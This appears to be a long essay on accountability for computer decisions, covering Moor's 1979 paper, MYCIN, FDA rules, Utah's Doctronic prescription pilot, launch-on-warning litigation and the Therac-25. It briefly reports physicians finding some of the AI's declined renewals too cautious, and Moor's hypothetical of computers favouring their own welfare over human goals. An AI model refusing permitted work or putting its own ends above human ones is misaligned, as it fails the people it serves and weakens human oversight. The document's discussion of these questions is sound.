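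Other writers attack the page's stated premise. In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, the blogger Andy Masley argues that people hold computers to far higher standards than they hold one another, and can monitor and correct them much more invasively. He imagines a company that finds a few of its 20 million employees giving customers terrible advice, and announces that it will kill all of them and hire better ones. No company could treat its staff like that, but it can replace a faulty program everywhere at once. Masley accepts that nobody can socially punish a computer, but says such punishment is only a means to an end.

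By Bovens's definition, Masley is describing control rather than accountability, so his point counts more against the unstated premise. Like Kun's reply to the sanction argument, it works only if the company wants to correct its program.

Bonderud, writing on IBM's website, does not defend the ban either. He answers "Maybe" to the question of whether AI should be used for management decisions, and adds that it will almost certainly make some of them. Guy Pearce, a consultant he interviewed, would base the choice on the stakes. Pearce considers lending fairly low-stakes because the worst outcome is that borrowers default and the lender has to go to court, whereas a mistake about the order in which a hospital sees its patients could kill someone. He considers only the worst outcome for the lender, and leaves out applicants who are refused loans they would have repaid.

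### Every computer decision as a management decision

Some people keep the first sentence of the page but draw the opposite conclusion from it. *On the Paradox of Computational Accountability*, an anonymous blog post, states that computers cannot be held accountable, "therefore all computer decisions are management decisions". Under this version, a company may automate any decision it likes, but its managers must answer for the results.

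The reversal also depends on the unstated premise that management is accountable for every decision made in the company's name. This premise has a clear advantage over the ban as a rule that a court or board might adopt, because it deprives managers of an excuse.

However, the reversed slogan is ambiguous as a description of what happened. In the loan case, the bank's managers decided to use the program and chose its cut-off, but they did not decide to refuse this woman. The slogan therefore does not answer the gap argument, because managers can be answerable for a policy without being to blame for every mistake made under it. The woman can learn from the slogan whom to ask about the refusal, but not the reasons for it.

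The two versions can be combined. If everything a computer produces counts as management's decision, then no computer makes a management decision, and a company cannot break the IBM rule no matter how much it automates.

### Whether computers decide at all

The American philosopher James Moor rejected this attempt to remove the problem by definition. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) starts from the same fact about computers as the IBM page but reaches a different conclusion. Moor argues mainly against Weizenbaum and does not mention the IBM page.

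Moor first distinguished two senses of making a decision. The narrow sense covers only selecting a course of action, as when someone picks a card for a conjuror. The broad sense also includes investigating and weighing the options beforehand. He used Samuel's checkers program, which compared possible moves before choosing one, to answer the objection that a computer decides only in the way a tossed coin does. He noted that a person could use the same scoring formula, though much more slowly, and would still be deciding. He also did not think that deciding had to be conscious, since people make complicated driving decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

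Another objection is that people decide and merely use computers to do it. Moor replied that this confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. Many people may be able to make presidential decisions, but only the president has the power to, because voters conferred it under the Constitution. Voters use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. In the same way, people can give a computer the power to decide. He thought it important to say so openly, because "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control", and people who deny that computers decide will underestimate how much control they have given up.

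### Records and justifications

Moor treated how well computers make decisions as an empirical question. He criticised the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had predicted in 1958 that machines would handle the full range of human problems in the "visible future". He was equally unconvinced by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought further significant progress extremely unlikely. Mathematical logic did not settle the matter either, because although no computer can work out for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, people can't do any better. Moor thought that, for most intellectual activities, nobody yet knew whether computers would match people. That assessment reflected the evidence in 1979 and was bound to go out of date, unlike his claim that evidence should settle the question.

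The kind of evidence needed depends on the decision. Some decisions have clear standards, such as bets on which horse will win a race. If a gambler regularly picks winners, it hardly matters that he cannot explain how. Other decisions, such as a professor's grades, have fuzzy standards. Nobody can count how many grades were correct, so a sceptical colleague has to look at the professor's justifications for individual grades. Moor believed computers could pass this kind of test too, and cited MYCIN, which could explain its medical advice to a physician. He thought that examining a program's inner workings could also help, but that it was not essential if the program performed well enough.

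This gave Moor an answer to Weizenbaum's claim that computers acting as judges or psychiatrists would always decide on bases that no human being should accept. Moor asked what "bases" meant. If it meant the justifications a computer could give, those might conceivably be excellent, with detailed precedents or even a superb theory of justice. If it meant the computer's internal operation, Weizenbaum had not shown why that must always be unacceptable. Moor added that an outsider can be competent, as a foreign doctor may treat a community better than any of its members could. But his answer is mostly about competence, which was not Weizenbaum's main concern.

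The same emphasis limits what Moor's tests can do for accountability, and they leave the reasons argument largely unanswered. Moor wanted justifications as evidence that the machine is competent, so he saw little need for them where a good record already showed this. A horse has no complaint if a gambler bets against it without giving a reason, but a person may well have a complaint if a reliable program refuses her a loan without giving one, because its success with thousands of other applicants does not show whether it was right about her.

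### Three dubious maxims

Even a competent computer might not be the right decision-maker, and Moor considered three rules that would limit its use. He called each a "dubious maxim" because it reflects an important concern but fails as a general rule.

One proposed rule is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make themselves. A computer that told people which shoe to put on first would be a pointless intrusion. But if a computer chose treatments that saved many more lives than the doctors' choices, the doctors' wish to decide would not justify letting patients die.

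Another is that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. Moor replied that some work, such as certain factory jobs or long space flights, is so tedious or dangerous that it might be better to accept somewhat worse decisions to spare people from it.

Moor thought the most reasonable maxim was that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. He challenged it by imagining a world in which human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year. Computers drive much more safely, but the accident rate soars whenever people override them. He argued that in that world there is a persuasive moral case for not letting people override the computer's driving decisions.

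The example works only if people cannot tell when they should intervene. If passengers took the wheel only when the computer was about to hit something, their overrides would save lives. The example also covers only overrides by passengers, and a government could still order every car of that model off the road. In a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Kuflik, Moor's case counts against intervening in individual decisions but not against periodic review. It does conflict with the philosopher John Ladd's 1989 argument that people must keep the ability to take back control wherever a computer error might be disastrous.

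Removing the override also changes who can fairly be blamed. A passenger who has no way to stop the car cannot be at fault for failing to stop it. The people who decided to remove the controls have to defend that choice with the accident figures.

### The one prohibition

Moor did accept one permanent ban, that computers should never decide people's basic goals and values, or which of them take priority. His examples included human life and happiness, the reduction of suffering, and the search for truth. People judge other decisions by these goals, and by definition have no further goals by which to judge the basic ones. Since people want computers to work for human ends, they should not let a computer replace those ends, for example by promoting the welfare of computers at the expense of human welfare. He thought the ban would restrict computers very little in practice, because people rarely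 change their basic goals.

The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson argued in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025, *Minds and Machines* 35, no. 2) that the ban cannot keep computers from choosing values, because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined with computer decision making. She and John Snapper had reprinted Moor's paper in their 1985 anthology *Ethical Issues in the Use of Computers*, where it closed the part on responsibility, according to Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985*.

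Moor's driving example illustrates the difficulty. A computer that drives has to decide how much to slow down near a school, and so how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk. Its designers can fix some of these trade-offs in advance, but they cannot list every street and kind of weather. In the remaining cases the computer in effect decides how to prioritize safety and convenience, and Moor's ban covers priorities as well as goals.

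He could instead ban computers only from replacing the goals that people have given them, and this narrower rule fits his own examples best. But it would no longer separate ordinary decisions, which a computer may make, from decisions about values, which it may not. People would have to look for the priorities in ordinary decisions and check whether they accept them.

### "One cannot sue a computer"

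At the end of the paper, Moor accepted the premise of the IBM rule, that a computer cannot be held accountable. The computers he had in mind are not persons. They can cause harm, but they are not legally or morally responsible for it, and "one cannot sue a computer". From this he concluded that people remain responsible after they install the machine. Whenever a computer makes decisions, they must ask what it is competent to do, how that has been shown, and why, given their basic goals and values, it is better for a computer to decide than a person. He warned that economic incentives could easily discourage people from asking these questions.

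In one of Moor's examples, a company spokesman announces that a computer has decided there should be a 20% layoff, when it has only worked out which 20% of employees have the least seniority. Somebody else chose to dismiss a fifth of the staff and to start with the newest. Asking what the computer was competent to do would reveal this immediately.

The IBM rule would not help these employees. The computer made no management decision, so the company has obeyed the rule and is still using the computer as an excuse. The reversed slogan works better because it treats the layoff as management's decision, whatever the spokesman says. If somebody asks Moor's questions and gets an answer, the answer can also reveal how the company really made the decision.

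Moor gave the duty to ask questions to "humans" in general, without saying which ones. In his example, the managers already know the answer and have a reason to keep quiet. The employees have a reason to ask, but they may have no right to a reply. A duty to ask questions creates accountability, in Bovens's sense, only if someone outside management can ask them and the managers have to respond.

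## Expert systems and the physician who signs, 1975–2026

Buchanan was working on MYCIN when he asked how a program could give a manager enough information to accept responsibility for its output. Edward Shortliffe developed MYCIN at Stanford in the 1970s with Buchanan, the physician Stanley Cohen and others. It was an early expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules of thumb to a narrow field, and it advised doctors on antibiotics for severe infections. Doctors often had to start treatment before the laboratory had identified the organism, so they needed advice on what it probably was and which drugs would work against it.

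### How MYCIN explained itself

MYCIN held most of its medical knowledge as production rules, each of which gave a conclusion to draw if certain conditions were met. One of them ran roughly as follows:

> If the organism is Gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and the patient's defences against infection are weakened, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Pseudomonas*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, an expert's estimate of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose the laboratory is sure of the first two conditions, so each counts as 1, and the doctor is fairly sure of the third and rates it 0.8. MYCIN multiplies the lowest of the three values by the rule's factor, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If another rule supports *Pseudomonas* with a strength of 0.4, the program adds 0.4 of the gap between 0.48 and 1, which gives 0.48 + 0.4 ×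 (1 − 0.48), or about 0.69.

The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it gathered the rules that could identify it and checked their conditions. If it had no information on whether the patient's defences were weakened, it tried other rules that could establish this, and if those failed, it prompted the doctor for the answer. A consultation was therefore a series of typed questions, most of which the doctor could answer in a word.

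When MYCIN prompted the doctor for information, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. The program then displayed the rule it was testing, the conditions already established, and the condition it needed the answer to check. Typing WHY again displayed the larger goal that the rule served. The command HOW listed the rules and findings behind a conclusion the program had already reached.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that people are more likely to accept a program's advice if it can explain itself. For accountability, it matters more that an explanation can give a doctor grounds to reject the advice. A doctor who suspected that a sample was contaminated could see that the diagnosis depended on it and disregard the result. Weizenbaum had complained in 1972 that nobody knew the criteria large systems used to make decisions, but a doctor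 using MYCIN could read its criteria one by one and still have time to choose another drug.

MYCIN's explanations had gaps. In early versions, ordinary program code chose the drugs, so MYCIN could explain its diagnosis but not its choice of treatment. William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, also argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that such rules rest on deeper knowledge about disease, which the program did not contain. His best-known example is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. The rule exists because the drug discolours developing teeth, but a doctor who asked MYCIN would see only the rule, and could not judge from it whether to make an exception for a child with a life-threatening infection.

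MYCIN also gave its reasons to the doctor, not the patient. This largely met Buchanan's requirement, but it met the reasons argument only if the doctor passed the explanation on.

### The 1979 evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, *Journal of the American Medical Association*, 1979) compared the program with doctors. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a program was involved.

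| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5–62.5% | 3–5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN led the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80, and by the majority measure it only tied with the hospital's own doctors. However, those doctors had tended to prescribe more drugs. They gave two or three in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases is a small sample, but the result was good evidence that a program could choose antibiotics for meningitis about as well as specialists.

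The judges also disagreed with one another a good deal. In one case four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while four others added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. A doctor could have followed or overruled the program in such a case without making an obvious mistake. Specialists may not agree on what the program's errors are, so it is hard to define checking its advice as catching them. The study did not test such checking, since the judges rated prescriptions and nobody treated a patient with MYCIN's help.

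### Why hospitals did not use MYCIN

Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. People often attribute this to doctors' or hospitals' fear of being sued, but the program's developers gave that reason much less weight. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) wrote that MYCIN was running in a research setting and that routine use would require further evaluation of its reliability and effectiveness. Three years later, Yu and colleagues listed "legal implications" among the remaining questions, alongside cost, the effect on patient care, and whether practising doctors would accept the program.

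MYCIN faced more immediate obstacles than liability. It covered only a few kinds of infection and ran on a large shared research computer, which most hospitals did not have. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, begins with instructions for correcting typing errors, because the doctor had to enter the facts of the case at a terminal. These problems would have kept MYCIN off most wards even if there had been no legal objections. Fear of liability may have added to them, but the program never got far enough for anyone to find out.

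### The program advises and the physician answers

American medicine and law nevertheless settled on the division of labour that MYCIN's designers had assumed, in which the program advises and the physician decides and answers for the result. The physician Randolph Miller, the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner and the lawyer Alan Meisel examined its legal basis in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 1985. A central question was whether the law would treat a medical program as a service, in which case a patient would have to prove negligence, or as a product, whose maker might be strictly liable for a defect. When a physician reviews the advice, the program is more like a textbook than a faulty pacemaker, and most of the responsibility stays with the physician.

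The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, took a similar approach in a draft policy of 1987, revised in 1989. It proposed to leave many programs alone if "competent human intervention" would occur before their output could affect anyone's health. The agency never completed the policy and withdrew it in 2005, but Congress enacted a related idea in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The act exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if it makes recommendations to a health professional, does not analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. The last condition is meant to keep the professional from relying primarily on the software.

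The FDA interpreted that condition in guidance from 2022, which it revised in January 2026. The FDA expects developers to describe in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in testing. It does not regard review as independent if the decision is too urgent to leave the professional time for it, which was Wiener's point about criticism that comes too late. Under the 2026 revision, the agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software merely because it offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate.

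Both the 1980s draft and the 2016 act replace official scrutiny of the program with a professional's scrutiny of its advice. That is reasonable if the professional can check that advice. MYCIN showed the doctor the rule and the findings that led to a particular conclusion. A description of a modern system's training data and average accuracy helps a doctor judge how far to trust it in general, but may not help her see that it is wrong about a particular patient.

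### Whether doctors can check the advice

In a study that JAMA published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. When they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model, their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. When the researchers also gave them an explanation, an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, the drop was about 9 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. Some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease, which was a reason to reject the model's advice, but the clinicians often followed it anyway.

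Training may not solve the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. All of them could consult a language model's recommendations on six cases, but the researchers planted errors in three of the cases for half of the physicians. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the group that received sound advice. Both experiments are evidence against the assumption that a competent professional will reliably notice bad advice, even when an explanation is available. Because they used written cases and planted errors, they do not show how often patients come to harm.

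The prospect of a lawsuit may also discourage doctors from disagreeing with an AI system. In an experiment with 2,000 US adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* found that people judged physicians less liable if the physicians had accepted the system's advice. A Brown University study described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) gave 652 adults a malpractice case about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. With no AI involved, 56.3% sided with the patient. That share rose to 72.9% if an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, but dropped to 48.8% when the researchers told participants that half of the system's flags were false alarms.

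A physician who expects to be judged in this way has a reason to follow the program even when her judgement is better. The law holds her responsible because she can think independently, but juries may penalise her for doing so. The last figure suggests that telling juries how often the system is wrong could partly remedy this.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot meant to phase out the physician's approval. An AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a renewal costs the patient $4.

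The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The system checks the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle, and looks up the latest prescription in a national database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew prescriptions for controlled substances, and it must refer complicated cases to a physician.

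In the first phase of Doctronic's pilot, physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. They review renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they have been sent, and from then on they review only a monthly sample of 5 to 10%. Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that the first phase was longer, with 250 reviews for each category of medication. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported seven months after the start that the pilot was still in its first phase. The pilot's published results therefore describe the old arrangement, in which a machine recommends and a physician approves.

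Even so, the physician is in a different position from a doctor using MYCIN, who examined the patient and entered the findings into the program. Doctronic's system questions the patient, and the physician reviews the information it has collected. If the system never asks the question that would have revealed a fainting spell, the physician may have no way of knowing about it.

Fierce Healthcare reported the results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks, because second opinions sought only after an objection can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. When the system declined to renew, physicians agreed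 69% of the time and otherwise considered it too cautious. All the reviewers worked with Doctronic, but the state has started an independent review.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that after about three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Later figures from the public radio station KUER, cited by Nonalgorithmic, show 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. That is too few to judge the risk of rare but serious mistakes reliably.

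### Who answers for a renewal in Utah

Under the agreement, anyone harmed by the system can seek any remedy from Doctronic that the law allows, and Doctronic accepts full responsibility for monitoring and operating the system. But no court has decided what such a patient could recover. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello said that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems, and that it is unclear whether an AI company would be responsible in the same way. She said courts have not settled the question mostly because nobody has asked them to.

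Doctronic says it has bought a malpractice policy that covers the AI, which it calls the first of its kind. The agreement requires the company to have adequate financial resources but does not mention insurance. A policy makes an injured patient more likely to be paid, which helps to answer the sanction argument, but it does not settle whether Doctronic owes her anything.

The agreement does waive professional discipline. The state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for authorising renewals without a licence, or against a physician whose only part in a renewal is to be "the named prescriber" and who has no contact with the patient. Once the physicians stop reviewing each case, a prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who has not considered it and will not have to explain it to the licensing authorities. Critics of the human in the loop often warn that a signature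 may become a formality, and the state has agreed in writing to allow this.

In Bovens's terms, the agreement has changed the forum. Doctronic reports every month to the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can demand more information or end the pilot at any time. This makes Doctronic accountable for the system's general performance, but it does less for a patient who wants to know why the system renewed a drug that was making her ill. The agreement requires a log of every decision point, but it exempts the system from a state telehealth rule that would have required it to give her access to her medical records. Other laws may still give her that access.

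The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April called for its immediate suspension. The board argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because patients who renew without reassessment may stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years. The state refused the next day. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), medical professionals had vetted the plan, and the pilot was safe because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it does not support the later phases, which are meant to eliminate that review. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe and effective.

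The federal rules fit the pilot no better. The Cures Act exempts software that makes recommendations to a professional, but Doctronic's system will no longer do that when it renews prescriptions by itself. The company instead claimed, according to Aguilar's *When is an AI doctor a medical device?* (2026), that the system practises medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. Aguilar interviewed more than a dozen executives and experts and found that the question was far from clear. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

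### Utah's draft law

On 24 November 2026 Utah published a draft law for clinical AI, which the legislature could take up in 2027. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient, before it reaches the patient, with the power to change or reject it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards does not count, so the second and third phases of the Doctronic pilot would not qualify. A clinician's sign-off would not be enough if she were too overloaded or rushed to assess the output properly, or knew too little about the case.

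Systems that act without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. The draft would treat whoever controls such a system as a health care provider, including the developer and anyone who can in practice configure or disable it. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. If Utah adopts this rule, it will largely settle the question Mello raised, and patients will not have to work out which company made the decisive mistake to be paid.

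Under the draft, the law would also presume that a clinician who reviewed wrong advice had met the standard of care if the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. This is fair to the clinician, given how badly doctors did at spotting planted errors. But the rule that treats controllers as health care providers applies only to systems that act before review, so a patient harmed by an error the clinician could not reasonably have caught would need another ground for suing the hospital or developer, such as carelessness in choosing or monitoring the system. The physician's review could therefore leave her with a weaker claim than if the machine had acted alone.

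## Missile warning, radiation machines and blame for software, 1979–1999

On 29 February 1984, Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London who lived in California, sued the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. Johnson feared that a computer could start a nuclear war without anyone intervening. He asked a federal court to declare it unconstitutional for the country to have, in peacetime, the capability to launch nuclear missiles on an electronic warning. His case relied on the authority argument, that some decisions belong to the holder of a public office.

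### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any enemy warhead has exploded. It is meant to stop an attacker from destroying the missiles in their silos. According to the National Security Archive (2019), this posture entered US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

The warning computers had recently given several false alarms. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on the live displays of the North American air defence command as a large Soviet attack. On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, a faulty chip produced reports of missiles that did not exist. Each time, officers checked the radars and satellites, found no attack, and concluded within minutes that the warning was false.

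Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, cited a Senate report on false alerts at a July 1985 hearing before the Ninth Circuit (1985), the federal appeals court for the western states. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers had held 3,703 routine conferences to evaluate missile displays, nearly seven a day. All of these resulted from sensors detecting something physical or from changes to the sensors, and the report warned that computers could also send false information. The figure supports Johnson's side because the system so often produced something that needed explaining, but it also supports the other side because people explained it every time. Johnson was concerned about a procedure too fast for people to do this.

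### Johnson's case and the government's reply

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. In a complaint printed in an August 1985 mailing-list digest (Moore and Horning 1985), Johnson claimed that launch on warning violated both provisions because the response time was too short for "competent judgment by the President or by his agents". In effect the system was autonomous, and a computer error could start a war that Congress had not declared and the president had not really ordered.

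One of the judges asked whether Congress could fix the problem. Brisson answered that its approval would settle the claim about declaring war, but not the claim that the president had handed his own discretion to a computer. The authority argument can therefore take two forms. In the first, the wrong office-holder set up the system, and the right one can fix that by approving it. In the second, the office-holder has to judge the particular case in person, so nobody can authorise the system.

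Brisson weakened this second, more demanding claim by conceding that Johnson would have no objection once a war had begun. If the country were already at war, Congress might not need to declare one, but the president would not have any more time to find out whether a warning was real.

A judge stated the claim about Congress more forcefully than Brisson had. He suggested that if a computer would launch the missiles without any human decision, then deciding to install the system meant deciding to fight a nuclear war whenever certain signals arrived. The reversed IBM slogan, that all computer decisions are management decisions, follows the same reasoning. On this reasoning, the launch is the president's own act, and the question is whether he had the power to commit the country in advance.

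John Penrose, for the government, said the issue was whether a court should consider launch on warning, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens. He relied on the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some matters to the elected branches. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962) the Supreme Court had listed the signs of such a matter, among them that the Constitution assigns it to another branch and that judges lack a workable standard for deciding it. Penrose argued that military affairs belonged to the president and Congress, and that Congress had approved the capability by paying for it. A judge objected that paying for something is not the same as approving it.

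Penrose also defended the capability itself, arguing that a submarine off the coast might hit Washington in three minutes, and that an enemy would be less tempted to try if it knew the United States could still respond. One judge agreed that this would be a powerful deterrent. The argument is a serious reason to accept a loss of judgement for the sake of safety, but it does not refute Johnson's claim that nobody would have time to judge.

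Johnson lost his case, which the district court had dismissed in July 1984 as a political question. The Ninth Circuit considered launch on warning again in 1988, in an opinion by Circuit Judge Beezer on a California resident's challenge. The courts never decided whether the policy was constitutional, so they never rejected the authority argument on its merits.

A similar suit might not do much better now, although the Congressional Research Service's *The Political Question Doctrine* reports that the Supreme Court appears to have narrowed the doctrine in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012). Under that ruling, a court should first ask whether a person claiming a right under a statute has read the statute correctly. Johnson relied on the Constitution and the United Nations Charter, and had no such statute.

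### Human control as a promise

Governments later promised part of what Johnson had wanted. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar commitment the same year. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, Congress included in its annual defence act a policy statement that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out the president's nuclear orders.

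The Lima statement is still a political declaration rather than a treaty. It does not define human control, give either country a way to check what the other is doing, or rule out launch on warning. Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’*, a critique from the early 1980s, warned that such a system would leave the decision entirely to machines, but added that the version most often considered would let the president or his proxy say yes or no. A president who says yes within minutes, based on a warning he cannot check, keeps formal authority and so meets the Lima statement's standard of human control, but the real authority may lie with the warning system.

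Changing this would mean giving the president more time. In 2013 Barack Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launching under attack, but the quick-reaction posture survived. The National Security Archive suggests it may have survived because he wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

### The Therac-25

Johnson had to argue from a disaster that had not happened, but while his case was before the courts, faulty software in a radiation machine called the Therac-25 was killing cancer patients. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25 and installed eleven of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of the patients died of the effects.

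The Therac-25 treated shallow tissue with a beam of electrons, spread out by magnets. For deeper tissue, it fired a much stronger beam at a metal target, which turned the beam into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The great danger was that the strong beam might come on without the target in place. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. AECL left most of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors but still put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the figure.

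Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what went wrong at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. Several parts of the program ran at the same time and shared information about the prescription:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, which most patients needed, when she meant "e" for electrons. She then moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen.
2. The program took the prescription to be complete and began setting the magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
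3. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor back up, typed "e" and returned to the bottom before the eight seconds had passed.
4. The part of the program that set the beam looked for changes only at the start of this period, so it missed the correction.
5. Another part did register the correction and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.

The screen showed the corrected prescription and "beam ready", but the machine's settings did not match the prescription, and the software did not check for a mismatch. Engineers call such a fault a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of several processes finishes first. This one occurred only when the operator typed quickly, as she had learned to do with practice at her job.

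On 21 March 1986 the operator turned on the beam, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units she had requested. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient, who had already felt something like an electric shock, was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. She couldn't see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. His prescription was for 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), and later simulations put the dose at between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. On 11 April the same thing happened to another of her patients, who died within three weeks.

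The operator was a human in the loop, since no treatment could start without her command. But everything she knew about the dose came from the machine she was supposed to control. The radiation was so intense that it overwhelmed the sensors, which then registered a low dose.

### The manufacturer's denials

By the time of the Tyler accidents, AECL had received several warnings. In June 1985 a patient in Georgia told the technician, "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. When the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, AECL said that it could not. After an overdose in Ontario that July, the company blamed a switch. It could not reproduce the fault but announced that its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.

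Partly because of this claim, hospital staff in Yakima, Washington, discounted an overdose when a patient developed striped burns in December 1985. They investigated her heating pad instead. AECL wrote to them that no malfunction of the Therac-25 could have caused the damage, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. It told the physicist in Tyler much the same after the first accident there, although the Georgia patient had sued the company four months earlier.

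That physicist, Fritz Hager, found the fault after the second accident. He and the operator repeated what she had done until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that he had to type faster.

A physicist in Chicago later found the same error in the Therac-20's software. The error had been blowing fuses for years, mostly when new students were learning to use the machine, but had injured nobody because the protective circuits shut off the beam. This is the best evidence that the programming error alone did not cause the deaths. AECL had also removed this protection from the Therac-25.

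### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Helen Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 to explain why people so often fail to answer for what computers do. In 1996 she identified four barriers to accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited these barriers in 2022 for systems that learn from data.

One barrier to accountability is the problem of many hands. Different people at AECL wrote the software, removed the interlocks, analysed the risks and answered the hospitals' letters. The hospital in Tyler treated a patient while its intercom was broken, and the FDA had let the machine onto the market after a simplified review. A single programmer wrote most of the Therac-25's software over several years and left AECL in 1986, so the software had an author, unlike the systems Weizenbaum had blamed for such confusion. AECL employees questioned by lawyers could not describe the programmer's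 training. Knowing that he had made the error would not have settled who was to blame, because somebody else had decided that his work needed no backup.

Nissenbaum's answer to this barrier is that several people can each be fully to blame for the same death. Damages are different, because if several companies owe a patient money, each payment reduces what the others owe. She seems right about the engineers who removed the interlocks and the managers who denied the accidents. Her answer doesn't help where each contribution was small and reasonable, but the Therac-25 is not such a case.

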